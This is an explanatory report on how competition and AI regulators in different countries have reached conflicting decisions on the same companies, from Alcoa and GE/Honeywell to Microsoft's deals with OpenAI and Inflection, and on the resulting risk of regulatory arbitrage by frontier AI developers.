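# Conflicting National Decisions on the Same AI Companies and the Risk of Regulatory Arbitrage

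## Why several governments can rule on the same company

National decisions conflict when authorities in different countries examine the same company, deal or product and reach different results. An authority is a public body that can rule on a company, such as a competition agency, a data protection agency or the EU's AI Office. Competition law, which forbids companies to abuse a dominant position or agree not to compete with each other, has produced such conflicts for decades. In the best-known case, the European Commission (the EU's executive body) blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell in 2001 after the US authorities had accepted it.

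Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, offer largely the same models across the world, and each country applies its own competition, privacy and AI safety law to them. Where the rulings differ, a developer may be able to arrange its business so that the more lenient ones apply, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. Governments may then loosen their rules to attract developers, insist on the rules they have, or try to review models together.

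A developer's home state is the country where it is based. A host state is any other country where it sells its products or where people use its models. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the United States is the home state, and the EU and the UK are host states. For the French developer Mistral, the EU is the home state and the United States is a host state.

### Territory and effects

A state's oldest claim to authority is territorial, meaning that its law applies to what happens inside its borders. This works well for a factory or a shop, but badly when an agreement between companies in one country costs people in another country money. US judges faced this problem in a case about aluminium.

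The US government had sued the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) for monopolising aluminium. Part of the case concerned Aluminium Limited, a Canadian company that took over Alcoa's foreign properties in 1928. In 1931 Limited and a group of French, German, Swiss and British producers set up a Swiss corporation, the Alliance, which gave each member a production quota. A new agreement in 1936 replaced the fixed quotas with royalties on output above each member's free allowance, and counted metal shipped to the United States towards the total. The judges concluded that Alcoa itself had not joined the Alliance.

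In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), Judge Learned Hand nevertheless held that Limited had broken US law. (The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, decided the final appeal because too many Supreme Court judges had withdrawn from the case.) Hand took it as settled that a state may punish conduct abroad that has "consequences within its borders". But he required that the companies had both meant to affect imports into the United States and actually affected them. Almost any limit on supply in Europe might have some repercussion in America, and prosecuting all of them would cause such "international complications" that Congress could not have intended it. Hand did not require imports to have fallen. The trial judge had found no material effect because imports rose in 1936 and 1937, but Hand rejected that finding because they might have risen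 further without the agreement.

Effects-based jurisdiction is the claim that a state may apply its law to conduct abroad because people at home feel the effects. Critics objected that it interfered with the internal trade of other states, which the territorial principle exists to prevent. American judges continued to apply it, and in 1993 the Supreme Court described it as well established for foreign conduct that was meant to have, and did have, a substantial effect in the United States.

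Hand also wrote that, as a US court, "we cannot look beyond our own law", so it did not matter whether Canada or Switzerland permitted the cartel. A Canadian judge applying only Canadian law could have upheld the same agreement, and neither judge would have been wrong. Most of the conflicts between authorities arise in the same way.

The EU's highest court adopted a similar rule much later, in a case about the American chipmaker Intel. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion. It found that Intel had given rebates to Dell, HP, NEC and the Chinese company Lenovo on condition that they bought all or nearly all of their main processors from Intel, and had paid manufacturers to delay, cancel or restrict computers with chips from its rival AMD. Intel disputed, among other things, the Commission's right to judge its 2006 and 2007 agreements with Lenovo. According to Inside Global Tech's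 *The European Court of Justice's Judgment in Intel* (2017), those agreements covered chips that Intel made and sold outside Europe for computers built in China.

The European Commission may judge conduct abroad if its effects on the EU market are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted this "qualified effects test" in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017). It rejected Intel's argument that the only lawful test was the existing "implementation test", which asks whether a company carried out its practice in Europe. A lower EU court had already used the effects test in a 1999 merger case (Linklaters, 2017), but the highest court had not endorsed it before (Competition Bulletin, 2017).

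The three adjectives turned out to be less demanding than they look:

- For "foreseeable", probable effects were enough.
- The effect counted as "immediate" because the Lenovo agreements belonged to a strategy of keeping every Lenovo notebook with an AMD chip off the market, in Europe as elsewhere.
- On "substantial", Intel said that the number of machines was negligible. The judges looked at the whole strategy instead, since otherwise a company could cut one campaign into pieces that each escaped EU law.

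Intel did win on another point, and the Court of Justice of the European Union sent the case back for a new assessment of whether the rebates could restrict competition.

Intel had also warned that the Commission's approach would bring it into conflict with other competition authorities and expose companies to double punishment. The judgment rejects Intel's whole challenge to jurisdiction without answering that warning separately. Its reason for looking past the place of the agreement is that companies could easily evade the law if it depended on where they signed. Basing jurisdiction on effects mostly prevents companies from choosing their law this way, but it allows several states to claim jurisdiction over the same conduct.

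Article 2 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Placing it on the market means making it available there for the first time. This rule is closer to the territorial principle than to Alcoa, because the release happens in the EU and nobody has to prove an effect. Another clause covers providers and users of AI *systems* outside the EU when people use the output inside it. That clause does not mention general-purpose models, so a developer that never offers its model in Europe can fairly argue that the duties on such models do not apply to it.

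Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before release, apart from tests in real-world conditions. But the European Commission says that providers must still notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can be well before anyone in Europe uses it.

States are restrained from using all this reach mainly by comity, the practice of taking another state's interests into account when applying one's own law. Hand's worry about international complications is an early example. Comity is a weak restraint. In the 1993 Supreme Court case, British reinsurers pleaded that their conduct was lawful in Britain. Five of the nine judges answered that this created no conflict, because British law did not *require* what US law forbade and the reinsurers could have obeyed both. On that reasoning, a company cannot defend itself against one country's ban by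 showing that another country permits the conduct.

### Three kinds of ruling

A government can rule on an AI company in three ways, and a disagreement has different consequences in each.

Under merger control, companies must get certain acquisitions approved by competition authorities, usually before completing them. An authority may approve the deal, prohibit it, or require a change first, called a remedy, such as the sale of a division. A buyer can rarely acquire a company in one country but not in another, so one country's refusal may end the deal everywhere.

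An authority can order a company to change its conduct, as in the Intel decision or an order to stop using people's personal data for training. In these cases the authority judges what the company already does, and the company can often comply in one territory and carry on elsewhere.

A government can also allow or withdraw a model. Some authorities want to see a model before release, others can have it taken off the market afterwards, and the developer's home country can block its export. A developer can respond by not releasing the model in one country, but it is hard to leave one country out of a merger. Withdrawal only really works while the developer runs the model on its own servers. Once the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can keep a copy.

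A case can move between these categories. Under the AI Act, a developer may offer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to how companies settle EU competition cases.

### Arbitrage, shopping and breaking the law

The legal scholar Victor Fleischer gave an influential account of regulatory arbitrage in 2010. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, quotes his definition, in which a company manipulates the structure of a deal to exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". In his example, a company would get the corporate law that suits it best in Delaware but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, although its business is the same in both places. Fleischer argues that this makes sense only while the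 regulatory savings exceed the added costs, which here include losing the better corporate law. In the abstract reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), he adds that arbitrage shifts regulatory costs and distorts competition between regulators. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, compares it to financial arbitrage, in which a trader profits from two prices for the same thing, but in regulatory arbitrage the law creates the second price.

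Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds little agreement on what "regulatory arbitrage" covers and complains that some people use it for every kind of legal avoidance. A narrower meaning is more useful for AI, where the term can refer to arranging a business to fall under the more lenient of several sets of rules while doing much the same thing. A company can do this within one country by getting its product into a category with lighter rules. According to Pollman, Uber did so by organising its business so that drivers would not count as employees.

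Jurisdiction shopping is the form of regulatory arbitrage in which a company chooses which country's authority will judge it. In an example also from Pollman, Facebook changed its terms before the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. The change moved responsibility for the data of 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish office to its US headquarters, which was under less strict privacy law, while the service stayed the same. Doing this for users in the EU would have achieved little, because the regulation protects them even when a company outside Europe handles their data.

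Neither practice is illegal in itself. A company that shops for a regulator obeys the law of the place it has chosen, but a company breaks the law if it hides an agreement from the authorities or launches a model in a country while ignoring a duty to register it there. The lower EU court, for example, found that Intel had tried to conceal the anticompetitive nature of its practices. Pollman cites the term "avoision" for conduct that might be either lawful avoidance or illegal evasion.

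### Who can rule on a frontier developer at the end of 2026

In the EU, the European Commission can prohibit mergers or demand remedies, and can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaking competition law. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand information and access to a model, require measures against risks, and have the developer fined up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million. The European Commission's *Article 93* also lets it "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the power to fine backs that request. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies in scope. So far the Office has preferred what it calls technical compliance dialogues. National data protection authorities can also order a company to stop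 processing personal data.

In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can act to block mergers and stop anticompetitive conduct. Federal power over models is much harder to pin down:

- An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, as Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports.
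- The scheme is formally voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had finalised the details in August without publishing them. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.
- The Commerce Department can demand export licences, and Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that it did so in June for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.
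- The department's testing centre, CAISSI, is nominally independent, but its officials recently received a request to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Three US states have their own frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's has been in force since January 2026, Illinois's starts in 2027, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with New York's financial regulator by that date. The state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for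 later ones.

In China, the Cyberspace Administration leads on AI. Companies must file generative AI services with it before offering them to the public, and the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* records that local regulators have acted against unfiled services. The State Administration for Market Regulation can block mergers and punish unfair competition, and since a 2025 revision the unfair competition law also covers conduct abroad. The Ministry of Commerce can block exports of controlled technology.

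In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority can block mergers and impose rules of conduct on the largest digital companies once it has formally designated them. The data protection regulator can fine a company or order it to stop using personal data. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, but it cannot order developers to change or withdraw them.

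## How antitrust authorities reached opposite results on the same companies

Competition authorities usually publish their reasons, so outsiders can see where two of them disagreed about a company and why. Five such disagreements are especially useful here. Two of the companies involved, Microsoft and Google, now also build or fund frontier AI models.

### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas, 1997

Boeing agreed in December 1996 to buy McDonnell Douglas for about $13 billion. The deal would leave only two makers of large passenger jets in the world, Boeing and the European group Airbus. Both merging companies were American, but the EU reviews any merger above certain sales thresholds, wherever the companies have their headquarters. The thresholds at the time were combined worldwide sales of more than €5 billion and European sales of at least €250 million for each of two or more of the companies,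 according to European Sources Online's *EU prohibits US merger, July 2001* (2001).

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) closed its investigation of Boeing's merger with McDonnell Douglas on 1 July 1997 without setting conditions. Four of the five commissioners thought McDonnell Douglas was no longer a serious competitor in passenger jets. Most airlines had stopped considering its planes, so the merger removed almost no competition.

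The European Commission also thought McDonnell Douglas had weak prospects. But it found that Boeing was already dominant, with about 64% of the market, and that the purchase would strengthen it. Boeing would gain about six points of market share, a relationship with every airline that flew McDonnell Douglas planes, and a large defence business with publicly funded research.

The two authorities also treated the same contracts differently. American, Delta and Continental had each agreed to buy only Boeing planes for 20 years. The FTC found these contracts potentially troubling but did not make them part of its merger decision. The EU made Boeing give up the exclusivity.

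By July the dispute had become political, and President Clinton spoke publicly of possible retaliation if the EU blocked the deal. On 30 July the Commission approved it with conditions. Boeing promised that for ten years it would sign no new exclusive contracts and would keep McDonnell Douglas's passenger-jet business as a separate company. It also promised to license patents from government-funded research to its competitors. The Commission left the military side of the merger alone after the US government cited its defence interests. *Comparing Merger Policies* (Bergman, Coate et al., 2007) calls the EU's remedies substantial but "basically non-structural", meaning that Boeing did not have to sell any large part of the business.

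### General Electric and Honeywell, 2001

General Electric (GE) agreed to buy Honeywell in October 2000 for $42 billion. The two companies mostly sold different products to the same customers. GE made engines for large airliners and owned GECAS, which bought aircraft and leased them to airlines. Honeywell made engines for smaller jets, cockpit electronics (avionics), and aircraft parts such as landing gear.

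The US Justice Department found problems with the merger of GE and Honeywell in only two areas, military helicopter engines and the repair of certain Honeywell engines. On 2 May 2001 it announced that it would accept the merger if GE sold Honeywell's helicopter engine business and authorised a new company to do the repairs. The helicopter engine business had revenues of about $200 million, according to the department's *Justice Department Requires Divestitures in Merger Between General Electric and Honeywell* (2001). The European Commission sent GE its formal objections six days later. GE offered two sets of commitments in June, but the Commission prohibited the merger on 3 July.

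The two authorities had worked together throughout. Their cooperation agreement was ten years old, and their staff interviewed several witnesses jointly. They had much of the same evidence but drew different conclusions from it.

The Commission's main argument was a forecast in several steps:

1. GE was already dominant in engines for large commercial jets, with about 65% of outstanding orders for planes still in production.
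2. After the merger, GE could offer a discount to customers who took its engines and Honeywell's avionics together. Economists call this mixed bundling. Rolls-Royce had no avionics to offer and Rockwell Collins had no engines, so neither could match the package alone.
3. GECAS bought only planes with GE engines. It could start favouring Honeywell equipment in the same way.
4. GE Capital, the group's finance arm, could raise money cheaply. GE could therefore sell equipment at a deep discount and earn the money back years later on spare parts and repairs.
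5. Competitors would lose sales until they could no longer pay for developing new products. Some would leave the market, and customers would then have less choice and pay more.

Customers would gain from the first four steps, since they would pay less. The harm depended entirely on the fifth.

Majoras (2001) gave the American answer in *GE-Honeywell*, a speech that November. She was a deputy head of the Justice Department's antitrust division and had travelled to Brussels in June to discuss the case with the EU's competition commissioner, Mario Monti. She said GE's 65% came largely from one contract to supply every Boeing 737. Without the 737, GE had 44% of orders, Rolls-Royce 27% and Pratt & Whitney 23%, and customers described the competition between them as "fierce". GECAS bought less than 10% of aircraft, and US courts usually don't worry that a buyer can shut out competitors unless its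 share is at least 35 to 40%. Majoras argued that an authority should not hold GE's cheap capital against it, just as it should not penalise a company for good machinery or good managers.

Majoras was most sceptical about the fifth step, because Honeywell's competitors were large and profitable, they could team up to offer packages of their own, and Boeing and Airbus had good reason to keep them in business. She also said that US authorities had tried a similar theory in the 1960s and 1970s, under which a merger could be unlawful because it made a strong company more efficient and so hurt its rivals, but had dropped it in 1982. To bring it back, they would need to know how long the low prices would last, whether rivals would leave, how far prices would then rise, and for how long. Majoras did not think anybody could forecast this well.

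Other American officials were harsher. The Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, called the decision "off the wall". Arnold & Porter's *Transatlantic Divergence in GE/Honeywell* (2002) reports that Charles James, the head of the antitrust division, called the EU's approach "antithetical to the goals of antitrust law enforcement".

GE and Honeywell both challenged the ban on their merger in the Court of First Instance, the lower EU court now called the General Court. In December 2005 the court upheld the ban but rejected the most controversial parts of the reasoning behind it. *Court of First Instance Upholds Prohibition of General Electric/Honeywell* (Goodman, 2006) discusses the judgment in detail.

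The judges said the Commission had not shown that GE would gain from bundling its engines with Honeywell's avionics. Sometimes the aircraft maker chose the engine and the airline chose the avionics, so there was no single customer for the package. GE also made many of its engines in a joint venture with the French company Snecma, which had no reason to give up profits to help sell Honeywell's avionics. The judges accepted that GECAS's leasing had helped GE sell engines. But the Commission had assumed that GE would use leasing the same way to sell avionics, without checking whether the extra sales would cover the concessions.

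The Commission had also argued that GE could withhold Honeywell's engine starters from competing engine makers. The judges agreed that GE would have a reason to do this, because the profit on starters was tiny compared with the profit on extra engine sales. But withholding them would clearly have broken EU competition law. The Commission had not considered whether the risk of punishment would deter GE, and the judges treated this as a serious error.

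The judges upheld the ban because both companies sold products in three smaller markets: engines for large regional jets, engines for corporate jets, and small gas turbines for ships. In engines for large regional jets, GE had 90 to 100% of the order backlog for planes not yet in service, and Honeywell was the only other supplier. GE's engines went on planes with two engines and Honeywell's on planes with four, but the judges held that they competed indirectly because airlines chose between the planes.

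One sound reason is enough to uphold an EU merger ban, even if the others fail. In *Honeywell v Commission* (2005), Honeywell had concentrated on the bundling theory, so its case before the Court of First Instance could not succeed even if it was right about bundling. The Commission had at first told the judges that its reasons justified the ban "only when taken together", but it later called that statement "ill-considered" and said that each reason was sufficient. If it had kept to its first position, the court might have annulled the whole decision because of the Commission's errors on bundling and leasing.

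The judgment therefore does not settle who was right in 2001. On bundling and leasing, the EU judges found the evidence too thin, much as the Americans had. They asked for better proof but did not reject the theory. On the three smaller markets the conflict remains, because the Justice Department had looked at the same two companies and found no reason to act there. GE had offered to sell Honeywell's regional engine business, but the Commission doubted that it could survive on its own, and the judges accepted this.

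The judgment did not help the companies, whose deal had collapsed four years earlier. FlightGlobal's *Landmark decision on Europe's 2001 block of GE-Honeywell deal could ease way* quotes lawyers who thought the judgment would make later aerospace mergers easier because it left so little of the Commission's reasoning intact.

### Microsoft, 2001 to 2005

The US government sued Microsoft in 1998 for using illegal methods to protect its Windows monopoly, mainly against the Netscape web browser. An appeals court agreed in 2001 that Microsoft had done so but overturned an order to split the company in two. The Justice Department then reached a settlement that required Microsoft to share some technical information and to let computer makers hide its browser and other programs and promote competing ones. Microsoft could keep building its own programs into Windows.

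The European Commission went further in March 2004. It fined Microsoft €497 million for refusing to give competitors the information their server software needed to work properly with Windows, and for tying its media player to Windows. The Commission ordered Microsoft to supply the information and to offer a version of Windows without the player. The head of the US antitrust division publicly criticised the decision the same day. In December 2005, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission ruled against Microsoft for tying both its media player and its instant messenger to Windows. It fined Microsoft about 33 billion won and ordered two new versions of Windows, one without the media player and messenger and one with links to competing programs.

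The authorities disagreed about whether a dominant company may add a new feature to its main product. The US appeals court said judges should weigh the benefits of combining software against the harm, and the government then dropped that part of its case. The European and Korean authorities gave more weight to the effect on rival media players, whose makers had to persuade people to install a second program when Windows already included one.

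Unlike GE, Microsoft could comply with every authority's decision at once. It sold one version of Windows in the United States, added a version without the media player in Europe, and sold special editions in Korea. It had warned investors that it might withdraw Windows from Korea or delay new versions there, but it stayed in the market. The added European version cost the same as the normal one, and hardly anyone bought it. The EU order to disclose information about server software had more effect. After the Court of First Instance upheld the EU decision in 2007, Microsoft offered that information to competitors under worldwide licences.

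### Google Search, 2013 to 2024

Specialised search websites, such as price comparison sites, complained in the US and Europe that Google put its own services above theirs in its results. The FTC's five commissioners unanimously closed that part of their investigation in January 2013. They thought Google had changed its results page mainly to make it more useful, and that the harm to competitors was a side effect. Google made voluntary promises on other matters, such as its use of content from competitors' websites.

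The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service. It found that Google showed this service prominently at the top of its search results, while its ranking formulas pushed competing services down. Even the highest-ranked competitor appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results. The Commission required Google to treat competing services the same as its own. EU courts upheld the decision in 2021 and again in 2024.

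The results differed partly because Google had more than 90% of general search in most European countries, but around two thirds in the United States at the time of the FTC's decision. The other reason was that the FTC asked whether the new design was better for users, while the European Commission asked whether a dominant company had given its own service an advantage that it denied to others.

In August 2024 a US judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The ruling was about the billions of dollars that Google paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The EU's 2017 case against Google concerned different conduct, so the ruling does not show that the US has adopted the European view. Mehta had already thrown out a claim by several US states about how Google treated specialised search sites on its results page. US officials became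 much tougher on Google after 2013, but no US court has relied on Mehta's ruling to condemn the conduct that the EU punished.

### Microsoft and Activision, 2023

Microsoft announced in January 2022 that it would buy Activision Blizzard, the maker of the *Call of Duty* games, for about $69 billion. Three major authorities each reached a different result on the deal.

The FTC sued to stop Microsoft from buying Activision Blizzard, mainly because it feared that Microsoft would keep *Call of Duty* away from competing consoles such as Sony's PlayStation. In July 2023 a federal judge refused to halt the deal. Tzanaki's *Dynamism and Politics in EU Merger Control* lists the case among US authorities' failed attempts to stop companies from buying possible future competitors.

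The EU and the UK worried instead about cloud gaming, in which a game runs on a distant server and the player receives only the picture. Microsoft was already strong there, and both authorities thought it might keep Activision's games for its own service. Microsoft offered ten-year licences that would let competing streaming services carry the games. The European Commission accepted this in May 2023. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had refused a similar offer and blocked the deal three weeks earlier. It did not want to police Microsoft's promises for ten years in a fast-changing market, and it thought the licences would not cover every way a competitor might want to run its service.

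Microsoft then changed the deal. It agreed to transfer the cloud-streaming rights for Activision's existing PC and console games, and any released over the following 15 years, to the French publisher Ubisoft. The transfer applied everywhere outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Microsoft would own the games, but Ubisoft would decide which streaming services could offer them and at what price, so Microsoft could not reserve them for itself. The UK authority preferred this because it changed who held the rights and left much less to supervise. It approved the new deal on 13 October 2023, and Microsoft completed the purchase the same day. The FTC dropped its case in 2025.

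As a result, players' access to the same games depends on Microsoft's licences in Europe and, almost everywhere else, including the United States, on rights that Microsoft sold to satisfy the British regulator.

### Why the authorities disagreed

Some disagreements only reflect different markets. The US remedy in GE/Honeywell protected the American military, which bought the helicopter engines, and the EU had little reason to care about that market. Steenbergen and Walckiers (2010), then director general and chief economist of the Belgian Competition Authority, point out in *Mergers* that authorities with similar methods can reach different conclusions about the effects in their own territory, but argue that they can still agree on remedies. Market differences also explain a little of the Google dispute, but almost none of the argument over GE's jet engines, which airlines bought on a world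 market.

The US and the EU differed on Boeing/McDonnell Douglas mostly because they applied different legal tests. EU law then asked whether a merger would create or strengthen a dominant position. Boeing already had one, so even buying a failing competitor could count against it. The American test asked whether the merger would substantially lessen competition, and the FTC saw little competition left to lose. In 2004 the EU changed its test, which now asks whether a merger would "significantly impede" effective competition, with dominance as the main example. The Commission's guidelines on applying it date from 2004 and 2008, and it has published a draft that would replace both, according to TechFreedom's *Transcript of Rethinking Antitrust Podcast with Anna Tzanaki* (2026).

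In GE/Honeywell, economic theory mattered more than the wording of the law. Majoras thought the EU's idea of dominance was roughly the same as the American idea of market power. US and EU authorities disagreed over whether a merger between companies that do not compete can do harm by making the merged company too attractive as a supplier. US authorities had concluded that they should "rarely, if ever" interfere with such mergers.

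Majoras also suspected that the burden of proof played a part. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge before it can stop a merger, and its witnesses face cross-examination. The European Commission decides for itself, and in 2001 companies had to wait years for a court to review the decision. She thought the prospect of having to prove a case in court disciplined the American lawyers. EU court rulings partly support her view. Judges overturned three of the Commission's merger bans in 2002 and have since required much more solid evidence when the harm depends on how a company will behave later.

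Microsoft/Activision shows the same effect from the other direction, since the FTC and the UK authority both opposed the original deal. The FTC had to ask a judge to stop it, and the judge refused. The UK authority could block the deal itself, and a tribunal hearing an appeal would have reviewed that decision only for legal errors. If the two had swapped procedures, the FTC might have stopped the deal and the UK authority might have failed. Procedure is probably the easiest cause to underrate, because it has nothing to do with what the officials believed about the companies.

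National interest is the hardest cause to establish because no authority admits to acting on it. In Boeing's case, both sides were suspected of it, since Airbus was Europe's only large aircraft maker and Boeing was about to become America's only one. After the GE decision, members of Congress accused the EU of protecting European industry. But a foreign authority that helps a company's competitors is often helping other companies from the same country. The two companies that supported the EU in court in the GE case were Rolls-Royce and an American company, Rockwell Collins. American companies also brought some of the main complaints against Microsoft in Europe.

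### How common conflict is, and whether it is protectionism

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often authorities disagree. Bergman and colleagues cite a 2005 count by François Lévêque of 75 mergers that both the US and the EU had decided. They reached the same decision in 52. In 18 cases the EU approved a merger without conditions while the US imposed some, and the reverse happened in only four. GE/Honeywell had left the impression that the EU was stricter. Some of those 18 cases may only reflect local American markets, and most of the disagreements were about conditions.

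Bergman and colleagues estimated how each authority would have decided the other's cases. They could use confidential files because two of them worked at the FTC and one at the Swedish Competition Authority. They collected 112 mergers between competitors that the EU had investigated in depth, nearly all from before its 2004 reform, and 166 that the FTC had investigated between 1993 and 2003. Of these, they kept the 96 EU cases and 88 US cases in which the merged company might dominate its market. They counted an authority as having intervened if it went to court, banned the deal or obtained substantial changes to it, or if the companies abandoned the deal.

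For each authority they built a statistical model that estimates the chance of intervention. It uses facts such as market shares, the number of serious competitors, how hard it is for a new company to enter the market, and whether there was direct evidence of harm, such as customer complaints. They could then run the EU's cases through the American model and the FTC's cases through the European one. The 2007 draft of their paper, which a journal published in revised form in 2010 as *Comparing Merger Policies in the European Union and the United States*, gives these results:

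| | 96 EU cases | 88 US cases |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention by the authority that handled them | 65.6% | 80.7% |
| Estimated intervention by the other authority | 50.9% | 80.5% |

The EU was about 15 percentage points tougher on its own cases than the FTC would have been, but there was no difference on the FTC's cases. The FTC was tougher when a merger came close to creating a monopoly and the evidence was good, while the EU was tougher in marginal cases. Bergman and colleagues conclude that the two systems are "just different".

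They also simulated how often the two would agree, and estimated 78% for the American cases and 57% for the European ones, with Lévêque's 69% in between. The 57% figure probably exaggerates the conflict, because the simulation draws each outcome at random from its estimated probability, so even two authorities with identical policies would sometimes disagree. The European model also predicted fewer real decisions correctly than the American one (81% against 92%), partly because the published EU decisions contained less detail.

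Two of their findings bear on protectionism. In a typical hypothetical merger, the EU had a 74% chance of intervening. That chance fell to 53% if one of the companies came from one of the five largest member states, then France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK. It rose to 92% if Mario Monti was the commissioner, as he was for GE/Honeywell. They found no comparable effect of nationality at the FTC. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, which left out mergers that companies had withdrawn, found neither European effect, so these results may be fragile.

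Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick (2018), in *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?*, tested the accusation with far more data. They collected the more than 5,000 mergers that companies reported to the European Commission between 1990 and 2014, including the great majority that it approved without objection. They compared deals of similar size and ran dozens of regressions with different controls to see whether the Commission challenged deals more often when a non-EU company wanted to buy an EU one. It challenged these deals at the same rate as others or slightly less often, and American buyers fared no worse.

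This is good evidence that the EU does not systematically keep foreigners out, but weaker evidence that nationality never matters. Foreign buyers often have less existing business in Europe than European ones, so their deals should raise fewer competition problems, and an unbiased authority would challenge them less often. Unless the controls fully capture this difference, a challenge rate that is only slightly lower for foreign buyers leaves some room for bias. In a ProMarket article, Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick accept that protectionism may play an occasional role and claim only to have shifted the burden of proof to those who allege it.

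The two studies do not really contradict each other. Bergman and colleagues compared companies from the five largest member states with all others, so they counted a Dutch or Swedish company as an outsider, like an American one. Companies from large member states may have an advantage once an investigation becomes serious, because their governments carry more weight in Brussels. Such favouritism would hurt companies from smaller EU countries as well as non-EU ones.

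Conflicts between the EU and the US seem to have become less common since those years. *Does Merger Policy Converge After the 2004 European Union Reform?* (Bergman, Coate and colleagues, 2019) found that the EU became more lenient after the reform in cases where the merged company could raise prices on its own, which brought it closer to the US. *Investigating Transatlantic Merger Policy Convergence*, which covers 595 FTC and EU cases from 1995 to 2007, also points to increasing agreement.

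But the number of authorities that can disagree has grown. Until the end of 2020, the European Commission usually decided large mergers for the UK too. Microsoft/Activision was one of the first big deals on which the UK and the EU ruled separately, and they reached opposite results within three weeks. Political pressure on merger control may also be growing. Bradford's *Can EU merger control resist the turn towards protectionism?* finds little protectionism in the EU's past record, but growing calls from member states to use merger control to build up European companies.

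Nobody has been able to run the same test on cases like Microsoft and Google Search. Companies must report large mergers, so researchers can count the ones an authority let through, but there is no list of the abuses an authority could have pursued and did not. Bradford and colleagues argue that if the Commission were protectionist, this would probably have appeared in its merger decisions too, since the same department handles both mergers and abuse cases. However, they are reluctant to extend their findings beyond mergers.

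## What competition authorities have decided about AI companies

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic and supply them with computing power, but they have not bought either company. Microsoft also hired most of the staff of a smaller developer, Inflection AI, without buying the company. Competition authorities had to decide whether such arrangements were mergers before they could consider whether the deals were harmful. They have differed mostly over whether they had the power to review a deal.

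### Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. In return it received a share of future profits, the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products, and a contract as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but it had no vote on OpenAI's board.

In November 2023, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, concluded that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Under German law, a merger takes place as soon as one company gains a "competitively significant influence" over another, and the Bundeskartellamt thought Microsoft had probably gained this influence over OpenAI in 2019. But the authority can review a merger only if the target has substantial operations in Germany, and OpenAI had none in 2019, three years before it released ChatGPT.

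The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began its inquiry a month later, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him with Microsoft's support. UK law recognises three degrees of control: material influence over a company's policy, de facto control, and a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes. Each step up counts as a new merger. In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, which was too long ago to review, and had not reached de facto control since. In January 2025 Microsoft had loosened its exclusive contract so that OpenAI could buy more computing power elsewhere. CMA official Joel Bamford warned against reading the decision as a "clean bill of health" for the partnership.

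EU merger law applies only when a company gains lasting decisive influence over another. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said in June 2024 that Microsoft had not gained such influence over OpenAI. She turned instead to the rules on anticompetitive conduct, and her officials sent Microsoft questions about the exclusivity clauses in its agreement with OpenAI.

In the United States, the FTC can challenge a purchase of shares or assets of any size if it may substantially lessen competition. It chose to study AI partnerships first, and in January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about theirs. A year later, FTC staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to change cloud provider and could give investors access to sensitive information. They did not say whether any partnership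 was illegal. ChatGPT users have also sued Microsoft for making OpenAI use only its cloud, but a federal judge in California threw out their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its staff. It also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, reportedly for about $620 million. Inflection continued as a much smaller company with new managers.

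British, German and EU officials all treated Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger, even though Microsoft had bought no shares. They reasoned that a team with its know-how and a licence to its models can amount to a business. Only the British authority, the CMA, could examine the deal's effects. It approved the deal in September 2024 because few people in the UK used Inflection's chatbot and Inflection's models were not a strong competitor to Microsoft's.

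| | Microsoft/OpenAI | Microsoft/Inflection |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Influence since 2019, but no new step towards control, so no power to review | A merger, approved because Inflection was a weak competitor |
| EU | No lasting control, so no power to review | A merger, but too small for EU review |
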